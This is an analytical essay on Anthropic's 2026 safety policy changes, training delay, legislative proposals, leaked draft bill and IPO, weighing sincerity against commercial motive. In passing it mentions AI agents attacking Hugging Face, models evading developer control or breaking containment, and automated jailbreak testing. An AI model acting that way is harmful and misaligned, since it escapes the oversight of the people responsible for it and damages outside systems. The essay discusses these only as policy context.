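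The 2023 policy itself is better evidence for this view. Anthropic predicted then that the ASL-3 requirements would be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. It had considered reckless competitors and allowed for loosening the rules only if catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic therefore knew competition was a risk when it made the promise, and by its own account it gave the promise up before the danger it cited had appeared.

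Version 3.0's list of governance commitments also has no equivalent of the promise to keep a pause affordable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz lists complaints about the company from Nathan Calvin, who counts $500 billion in deals for computing power. Deals on that scale would make a long pause much harder to pay for.

The other interpretation is that Anthropic replaced a unilateral promise with a conditional one because it had concluded that pausing alone achieves little. That is consistent with its conditional pledge in June. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, concludes that admitting constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow. It also warns that other labs might use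 the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A unilateral promise may have been a sensible gamble in 2023, when Anthropic could hope others would copy it. But a commenter under the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that into the policy. The commenter calls the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

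Sincere concern for safety and commercial interest are compatible explanations for the change. Anthropic still promises to hold back while it has a significant lead, but not if holding back could lose it that lead. Someone who sincerely believes that a careful company must stay ahead would set this limit, and so would someone protecting revenue. The change does count against the most favourable view of Anthropic, which is that it keeps its promises even when rivals gain.

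Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on and made future coordination between labs and governments harder. This also affects the June pledge, because Anthropic is asking others to trust another promise about pausing.

### Did the policy require the November delay?

Anthropic's policy doesn't appear to have required it to postpone its next pretraining run. The most likely trigger would have been the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article credited jointly to Zinner and a bot, compares successive versions of the company's prospectus. Anthropic disclosed the training delay on 26 October, before it told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based the decision that it had met the threshold on its expectations for future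 models and its overall rate of progress.

Meeting the threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to a pause. Its plan for that stage is to do ambitious security research, monitor all critical AI development, assess alignment, improve in-house testing of safeguards and publish Risk Reports. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company graded one related goal as complete on 6 October, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system to find jailbreaks in its safeguards against biological weapons and compared the results with those of the outsiders it pays to look for them.

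The commitment to delay while clearly ahead probably didn't apply either, since Amodei describes the leading American labs as only a few months apart. He said Anthropic had acted "proactively", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The delay was therefore most likely discretionary. The policy may still have influenced how Anthropic used the time, because securing the weights and improving alignment are part of its plan for the threshold.

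The 2023 rule might not have required this delay. It let Anthropic begin a training run and pause only if a test gave a warning, whereas in 2026 the company waited before starting. But after a pause under the old rule, Anthropic generally had to put defined safeguards in place before resuming. Now, as Tech Trenches complains, the delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied by a standard it sets itself.

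The company also changed the threshold itself on 8 July 2026, specifying that it would not count as crossed if AI progress was steady or slowing overall, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. METR later examined the company's private data on its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a 1.97-fold speed-up in progress, just short of the doubling that the threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

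The timing of the July revision looks convenient for Anthropic. But four months later Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of forecasts, and a company trying to avoid that conclusion could have put off the declaration. By then, however, the declaration didn't require Anthropic to stop training. Under the 2023 approach, a similar finding could have forced a pause if the required safeguards weren't ready.

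## What the company asked of lawmakers

A law could require Anthropic to stop in situations where its own policy no longer does. On 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5 went on sale, the company published a framework for such a law, which Quartz (2026) described as a call for mandatory independent testing of the most powerful models. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far asked mostly for transparency because nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take. He thought Mythos Preview had ended that uncertainty and wanted binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether aircraft are safe to fly.

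Under his proposal, a qualified outsider would test every model above a certain size for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable. Labs would have to protect their weights and report safety incidents promptly.

None of these measures would have created the option to pause that Anthropic had asked for six days earlier. The government could have kept a model off the market, but the lab could have continued training the next one. Amodei thought lawmakers might need harsher measures, "perhaps relatively soon", but did not want to get ahead of the evidence. That caution is reasonable in a first bill, and the June post had said that a real pause needs other countries. Still, Congress could have given a regulator the power to stop an American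 training run without waiting for China, and Amodei didn't ask for that until November.

### Five principles for a federal law

The November essay went much further. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest account of its five principles, which would apply only to frontier labs:

1. **Risk assessment.** A lab would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when it began training the model or using it internally, as well as at release.
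2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would admit them, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. **A speed limit.** A much more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
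5. **Pacing.** Regulators would stop labs from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away. Amodei preferred capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, but left the values to an agency. Nobody knows how to measure these capabilities precisely, a problem that led Anthropic to rewrite its own thresholds several times and that the agency would also face.

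Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that they would restrain a lab that treated them as paperwork. He points out that Anthropic already keeps two documents, a compliance framework it wrote for California's law and the Responsible Scaling Policy it actually works from. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thought the whole plan was too weak. Common Dreams reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence.

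### The draft that Politico published

While Amodei was making these appeals, his company's lobbyists were showing members of Congress a confidential draft law with more modest proposals. Politico obtained the draft and published it on 16 October. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

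The draft would let the government stop a model, but only after several steps:

1. The Commerce Department would have to find a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
2. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
3. Commerce would have to make a detailed case to a federal judge in Washington, D.C. No other federal agency could suspend the model.
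4. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

The last two steps angered safety advocates most. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected because the bill requires the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it running. A judge would probably consider the second harm anyway, since the danger is the reason for the hearing. But a lab could appeal an order on the ground that the judge had neglected the harm to the lab, and Commerce would have no matching ground for appeal if it lost.

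"Imminent" is also a hard standard to meet. A judge might well decide that the internet takeover Amodei warned of in September was too far off to count, and Commerce would then have to wait.

The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including most of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the draft leaves child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. The most disputed clause would stop states from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. Calvin concluded that a court would find it harder to block a dangerous model under Anthropic's bill than under existing law.

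Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. FRONTIER would let regulators write detailed standards and would set requirements for evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves, and the labs they examined could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

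Bullock was nevertheless the draft's kindest critic. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes him calling it "pretty reasonable" and reports him saying it was more than other frontier labs had done. In posts that Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock credited the draft with giving auditors continuing employment and better access to information than FRONTIER does. FRONTIER's sponsors had also been criticized for seeking to override state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called their earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless they narrowed the override.

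The comparison with Anthropic's own public proposals is harder to explain than the one with FRONTIER.

| | June essay and framework | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from three causes | Unacceptable risk, or capabilities that outrun safety |
| Who decides | The government, with protections against favouritism | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Regulators |
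| Private evaluators | The government authorises and inspects them | They certify themselves | The government licenses them |
| State laws | Congress overrides them only with a strong federal law | Federal law replaces those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | States can go further in most areas |
| Wait before a model helps build its successor | None | None | 60 to 90 days |

The October draft is weaker than the June proposals on nearly every point, even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between the two. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed to the June framework's condition that Congress not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft doesn't meet that condition, so by Anthropic's own standard it should have left state laws alone.

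### Anthropic's answer to its critics

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on X within days. Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino described the draft as the June framework translated into legislative language and shared with a few congressional offices. It left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that his team was still working out whether they could become law.

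He conceded the most on state laws. He said the wording was "not precise enough", and that Anthropic would revise it to show that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that puts no limits on state or federal regulation. That constraint is real, but it doesn't explain why a company would offer limits on state powers at the start of a negotiation rather than concede them at the end.

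Cimino compared the procedure for blocking models to urgent workplace safety cases, where officials also go to court. Mowshowitz replied that in those cases the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the company, and that frontier AI also requires acting first and arguing afterwards. He wrote that the government had already done this to Fable 5 in June, but in a terrible, improvised way. He would prefer a formal power that a lab could quickly challenge.

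Cimino said the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds came from California law, and that it was probably time to look at them again. But that law, SB 53, uses them to determine what a company must disclose, while the draft uses them to determine when a judge may stop a model. Mowshowitz overstated the problem when he said that the Hugging Face attack, which came nowhere near either threshold, would have triggered nothing. The draft requires labs to report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems, and a judge could act on a risk before any damage occurred. Cimino also noted that a judge could halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model, which Mowshowitz conceded was a big improvement on earlier rules.

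Several critics attributed the draft's caution about federal power to the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic, which it had banned from the Pentagon in February and forced to suspend its best models in June. Mowshowitz wrote that the company worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Bullock made the point more sympathetically, saying that someone who takes safety seriously might still weaken the emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly.

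Fear of political abuse explains the judge and the high bar. Amodei had asked for protection against favouritism two days before the June shutdown, so he didn't invent the concern in response to it. But Cimino also said the draft wouldn't replace export controls, which the government had used against Fable 5. If he is right, the bill would have made it harder to block a dangerous model through the new procedure, but wouldn't have protected Anthropic from another shutdown like the one in June. Fear of the president also doesn't explain well why evaluators would be allowed to certify themselves, when the June essay had proposed that the government authorise and inspect them.

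### From SB 1047 to Capitol Hill

Anthropic had been cautious about binding rules before. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it, and asked them to focus on holding developers responsible for disasters instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. After lawmakers made some of the changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

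Amodei now says he has mixed feelings about SB 1047. He argues that fixed requirements written too early can miss the main dangers, and says that in Anthropic's own policy, rules that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. In 2026 he asked for enforcement before any harm occurs, which is roughly what he had resisted in 2024. He says he did so because the risks had become clear. A sceptic could answer that by then the company could easily afford the rules.

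Anthropic's record on transparency is more consistent. It supported SB 53 in September 2025, and Amodei says it also helped to pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. It also defended the states' power to make such laws. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company was lobbying Congress against a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and that this angered White House officials. Amodei wrote in the New York Times in June 2025 that the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy as a backstop, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

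Cimino says Anthropic's position hasn't changed since 2024, because the company has always accepted overriding state laws in return for a very strong federal standard. The October draft offered a federal standard, which the 2025 measure did not. So the two positions are compatible in principle, but only if the draft's standard is very strong, and even Bullock doesn't claim that it is.

The company has also put more money into politics. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It also spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting data-centre development in California. That spending served its need for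 computing power, and any AI company might have done the same. The donation is more interesting because it is over 200 times as large and went to a cause that most of the industry opposed, but how well it served safety depends on the laws those candidates pass.

Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a bipartisan AI safety bill, and that frontier labs were commenting on the text. Newsquawk, relaying unnamed sources who spoke to Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold. If so, the company has considerable influence in the Senate. But the report is third-hand, and a lab could hold up a bill because it was too weak or too strict.

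### The capture charge

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. In a statement responding to what he called inaccurate claims, Amodei stressed how much the company agreed with the administration. He mentioned a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, but that relationship ended badly a few months later.

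A costly rule can benefit a large lab if it keeps out competitors. Suppose testing, audits and lawyers cost every lab $50 million a year. A lab with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of it, while one with $500 million would pay 10%. If the rule kept out a competitor that would have cut the large lab's profits by $200 million, the large lab would come out $150 million ahead. Its support for the rule could therefore be self-interested, even if it complained about the expense.

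Anthropic replies that small companies wouldn't pay. The June framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic done in training) and that have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an AI research budget above $1 billion. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes, that leaves only the largest developers, including Anthropic. Anthropic also sells to startups, so it has some reason to want them to do well.

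This answers Sacks's complaint about startups fairly well, but it doesn't help a company that is just growing into a rival. In the example, a developer whose revenue rose from $490 million to $510 million would earn $20 million more and owe $50 million in new costs. A gradual phase-in would mostly solve that problem, and compliance would cost little compared with the chips needed to compete at the frontier. The fixed-cost argument is therefore a weak explanation of Anthropic's lobbying.

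Freedom Bunker reports a different version of the charge from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, who says that rules aimed only at labs with many lawyers let those labs write the rules and then shut others out. He also complained that Amodei wrote pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it, although Amodei had devoted a section of his June essay to how governments could abuse AI and what checks they need. But neither that section nor the exemption for startups addresses who writes the rules. The October draft illustrates the problem, because a lab wrote a bill that would let labs choose and pay their own unlicensed evaluators and would take away the states' power to demand more.

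Anthropic faces two opposing accusations of capture. Sacks thought it wanted too much regulation, and the safety advocates thought it was offering too little in exchange for overriding the states. The October draft supports the advocates' version much better, because a company trying to burden its competitors would hardly have made the rules so easy to satisfy.

### Rules that would cost Anthropic more than its rivals

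Support for rules that bind every frontier lab equally is weak evidence of motive. A sincere lab wants such rules because they let it slow down without losing its place, but a strategic lab may also want them because they look responsible and don't change who is ahead. Support for rules that require what Anthropic already does is no better as evidence. Anthropic publishes risk reports and gives evaluators access, so the first three November principles would mostly burden rivals that do neither.

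The speed limit, by contrast, would set a lab back most if it gets unusually large gains from its own models. Suppose one lab's new model makes its researchers 50% more productive than the old one did, and another lab's new model adds only 10%. In a 75-day wait, the first lab would lose about 38 days of work at the old pace and the second about eight. Anthropic is plausibly a lab with unusually large gains. According to Diario TI, METR attributed the near-doubling of the company's progress mainly to its use of its own AI.

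How much Anthropic would give up depends on how lawmakers define "much more capable." The wait would apply only to a model that meets that description, and a company that releases a slightly better model every few weeks might never trigger it. Rivals may also be making gains just as large. But if lawmakers defined the term strictly, this would be the first major rule that Anthropic had asked for and had good reason to fear.

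So far the request exists only in an essay. Cimino promised proposals on evaluators and on the pace of the whole industry, and the new Congress meets in January. If Anthropic's lobbyists then circulate a bill with licensed evaluators, a strict waiting period and room for stronger state laws, they will be asking for rules that would burden the company itself. Bullock doesn't expect them to. According to Diario TI, he responded to the November essay by saying that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever Amodei writes.

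## What warnings do for investors, customers and hiring

Lawmakers aren't the only people who hear Anthropic's warnings. Investors, customers and job applicants hear them too, and according to the marketing hypothesis the company gains from what they conclude. It could gain in four ways:

- A warning advertises capability. If a model is too good at hacking to release, it is probably good at ordinary programming as well.
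- It builds trust with cautious buyers, such as banks, which may prefer a supplier that admits what can go wrong.
- It attracts engineers and researchers who worry about AI and want an employer that worries too.
- It raises the value of being ahead. If AI will soon build its own successors, a small lead today could become a very large one, and investors should pay more for the company that has it.

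A warning helps Anthropic with investors, customers or recruits only if they believe it and favour Anthropic over its rivals because of it. A warning about AI in general promotes OpenAI's models about as much as Claude. The June post was more useful to Anthropic because much of its evidence concerned Claude's work inside the company, but anyone making the post's argument honestly would have needed the same figures.

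Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic's published warnings make it harder for the company to deny that it knew about the risk.

### The listing

Anthropic gave no price or number of shares when it announced its confidential filing on 1 June. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that the company made five confidential amendments before publishing its prospectus on 26 October, and that an amendment on 2 November added most of the missing financial figures.

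On 18 November Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above its projected range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offer price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, and the widely reported valuation of $2 trillion is based on that price. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported a first-day close of just over $97, which works out at roughly $1.75 trillion.

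Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) valued their stakes at nearly $150 billion at the offer price. A 1% rise in the share price from that level is worth about $1.5 billion to them, so they have a financial motive to raise it.

Anthropic did not urgently need the money, though. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised at the end of June. But it had $895 billion in contractual obligations by November, so it will need far more than it has over the coming years. Mowshowitz also explains that the founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't vote to end a safety measure that costs them money, and the founders can't easily blame shareholders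 if they end one themselves.

### Two accounts of the same delay

Anthropic disclosed the training delay in the part of the prospectus that lists risks to the business. It warned there that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. (The headline is wrong about the halt. Amodei later wrote that the run had been due to start in November, so in October there was nothing yet to halt.)

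*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft of the filing, which they had seen in September. Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said that the returns on it were unclear, but also said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. These statements are compatible, since a company can expect a reward without knowing its size. Anthropic was more definite about new models, which it said drive customer usage and therefore revenue. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier.

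The October prospectus and the November essay both say the delay could set Anthropic back against its rivals. They give similar lengths for it, "more than a month" in the prospectus and "at least six weeks" in the essay. NDTV, Tech Trenches and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) all report that the prospectus attributed the delay to protecting the weights from theft. But in the essay passage that StanislavKrym copied out, Amodei gave two main reasons, security and alignment.

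The added reason, alignment, matters because it protects everyone else, whereas any company would guard a very expensive asset. Anthropic may have had both reasons from the start and told investors about the one that concerned their property, or it may have added alignment later. The published accounts don't settle which, but the theft explanation has stronger legal backing.

Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, had a false statement or a misleading omission about something important. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone. Regulators also read the drafts, and The National Law Review notes that they may ask a company to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks. Amodei's essay also carried some legal risk, because Anthropic was a listed company by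 then, but investors who sued over it would generally have to show he misled them knowingly or recklessly. So Anthropic is very unlikely to have invented the delay.

The same liability makes the rest of the risk section less informative. A company can face serious trouble for omitting a risk but little for listing an unnecessary one, so its lawyers list every risk they can. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A warning that safety measures "could" reduce revenue is therefore weak evidence of how much revenue Anthropic expected to lose.

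Anthropic went further than most companies. Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages of risks in the 261-page main body of its draft, or 31%, compared with 14% for SpaceX. They also found that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology might cause human extinction. A critic could see this as support for the hype theory in an official document.

Mowshowitz read the public version and had the opposite complaint. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as routine, and tried to sound like a normal company. He thinks it was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Both descriptions can be true, because most of those pages can be about hackers, lawsuits and competition. If Anthropic thought that fear of superintelligence raised its valuation, it had reason to emphasize that fear in the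 prospectus. Legal caution may explain why it didn't, and investors had already heard the warnings elsewhere.

The growth plan in the prospectus gives the marketing hypothesis better support. According to Mowshowitz, the plan centers on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. So the danger described in the June post is also the growth plan described to investors in October. Someone who believes the warning has a reason to want the shares, whatever Anthropic's reason for giving it.

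In a message on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and not to give in to business or political pressure. This promise is broader than what Mowshowitz found in the prospectus. As he read it, Anthropic was offering embedded evaluators unilaterally and leaving other pacing to the industry as a whole.

### The share price on 30 November

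Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, and concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a drawback. By the end of the day the shares were up 15.9%, to $106.45, according to WPXI.

Economists try to isolate the effect of an announcement with an event study:

1. They use earlier trading days to estimate how the share usually moves with the market.
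2. They work out the expected return on the day of the announcement, which is *α* + *β* × the market's return. Here *β* measures how strongly the share follows the market, and *α* is its average return when the market is flat.
3. They subtract this from the actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return.
4. They compare the abnormal return with the share's ordinary unexplained swings, to see whether it could easily be chance.

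If *α* is zero, *β* is 1.5 and the market rises 1%, the expected return is 1.5%. A share that rises 7% then has an abnormal return of 5.5%.

The method usually needs months of earlier prices, but Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the essay, and the price had swung widely. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that it fell from $111.50 at the opening to $73.85 on 25 November. It then rose about 11% on Friday 27 November, the last trading day before the essay appeared. If the standard deviation of the unexplained daily swings was 8%, an abnormal return would need to be almost 16% to pass the usual statistical test, and a morning's rise of 7% falls well short of that.

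An event study also assumes that nothing else important happened that day, but the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes as of 1 December. Funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares around the close on 30 November, regardless of the essay. Other investors knew this was coming and could buy beforehand. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) linked the index change to Friday's gain and to a rise of more than 3% before the market opened on Monday. It appeared at 8:53 a.m. in New York, 14 minutes before the timestamp on Lotz's article about the essay. More than half of the day's gain came after the 7% rise that Tech Trenches mentions, which fits buying at the close better than a reaction to news from before the opening.

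There is no standard amount to subtract for the index buying. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). When everyone knows the date, some investors buy early to sell to the index funds, and the price can rise or fall.

Even the part of the rise that came from the essay may not have been due to the warning. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude had sped this up. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that this remark drew attention and that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading. An investor who sold Salesforce because Claude can help replace it had a good reason, unrelated to safety, to buy Anthropic. The delay had been public for five weeks, so investors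 should already have taken it into account.

A 7% rise added roughly $116 billion to Anthropic's value, so a rise of less than 0.1% would have covered a delay that cost $1 billion. No event study could find an effect that small in a share that moves by several percent a day. The price on 30 November makes it unlikely that investors were horrified by the delay, but it can't show whether the announcement added at least as much value as the delay cost.

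### Customers

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) cites a Fortune interview in which Amodei said that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. His claim is about the product. A bank can choose Claude because it follows instructions reliably, even if nobody there has read Anthropic's warnings about recursive self-improvement.

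Anthropic's revenue did grow, to $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran. But the company kept releasing new models in that time, and in its draft prospectus it credited new models with driving revenue.

Quarterly revenue shows little sign of a boost from the warnings. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Together with the $16.3 billion that The National Law Review reports for the first half of the year, this implies that revenue grew nearly 150% in the second quarter, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Growth was therefore faster in the second quarter, which ended less than four weeks after the call for an option to pause, than in the third, when the September essay appeared. The slower growth isn't evidence that warnings put customers off either. Mowshowitz mentions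 stronger competition from OpenAI, several Claude models that people disliked, and claims that demand dips in the summer.

He also mentions Fable's data retention, which Anthropic discusses in the prospectus. Some business customers have good reasons not to want a supplier to store their data for 30 days, so warnings may help sales while safeguards hurt them. A company that cared only about marketing would want strong warnings with few restrictions, and Anthropic's filters and retention rules don't fit that description very well.

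None of these figures measures whether a warning makes customers trust a company more, think its models more capable or buy more from it, and neither Anthropic nor its critics have put forward a survey or experiment that does. The restriction of Mythos Preview in April doesn't settle the question, because the model Anthropic publicly called too dangerous to sell was also unusually good at hacking. Customers who wanted it afterwards may have wanted that capability and ignored the warning.

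An experiment on how warnings affect business buyers wouldn't be hard to design. A researcher could show buyers the same description of a model and randomly assign them to see a warning about AI in general, a warning about that particular model, or no warning. The researcher would then ask every buyer how capable and trustworthy the model seemed, and offer them a real trial. If 30% of buyers normally accepted the trial and a warning raised this to 33%, the study would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic could run this experiment on visitors to its own website, though it would have little reason to publish a result showing that warnings help sell its models.

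### Recruits

The best evidence for any of the four benefits comes from Amodei. In Part 2 he wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates since its founding, and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. As chief executive, he is well placed to know why people say they joined. He was more cautious about customers and the media, where he saw a similar dynamic only "sometimes".

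Candidates' stated reasons for joining Anthropic may differ from their actual ones. Mowshowitz raised the main doubt, which is that candidates may praise a safety practice to fit in. Stock that might multiply in value is also a strong reason to join, though few candidates would mention it first in an interview. Anthropic could check by comparing how often candidates with rival offers accepted its own before and after a major warning, or by anonymously asking staff why they came a year after they joined. Amodei is also describing practices, such as a published safety method, and warnings may not have the same effect.

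I think a reputation for safety is most likely to help a lab in hiring. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September and $35 billion in revenue over the previous year, so a few excellent engineers can be worth a great deal to it. But the reputation also constrains the company, since people who joined because of a promise will notice if the company breaks it. They can then resign or talk to reporters, which gives them leverage that customers impressed by a warning don't have.

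### From benefit to motive

Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy works only if careful behaviour wins staff and customers. The company would therefore hope to benefit from its warnings whether it was sincere or cynical, and would probably talk about those benefits just as openly either way. The fact that it profits from the warnings doesn't establish the profit motive that critics often infer.

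Suppose someone initially thinks a lab's warnings are equally likely to be sincere or marketing. They expect the warnings to help the company with 90% probability if they are marketing and 80% if they are sincere. Learning that the warnings did help raises the probability of marketing from 50% to 53%. Stronger evidence of the benefit, such as a clean event study or a large survey, would make them more certain that the warnings helped, but would hardly change the 53%.

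If the warnings turned out to lose Anthropic money, that wouldn't prove they were sincere either, since they could have been an advertising campaign that failed. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, years before he had a company to promote, which is decent evidence that he believes in the danger. But a person can believe a warning and still time it to help the share sale most. To show that Anthropic made a warning for commercial benefit, a critic needs evidence about the decision itself, such as a memo weighing the June post's effect on the listing, or a warning that the company shelved because it would have hurt sales.

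## What employees and outside evaluators report

People inside the labs see unreleased models and hear conversations that outsiders don't. Their accounts can help show whether the people building AI believe the warnings and whether the work has slowed.

The largest collection of such testimony is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of several frontier labs published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever became necessary. So the employees, much like Anthropic in June, wanted the ability to slow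 down rather than an immediate slowdown.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Amodei and worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs such as Thinking Machines. By 2 August there were 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI also said in a company statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that the world would at some point need to pace AI if progress became fast enough.

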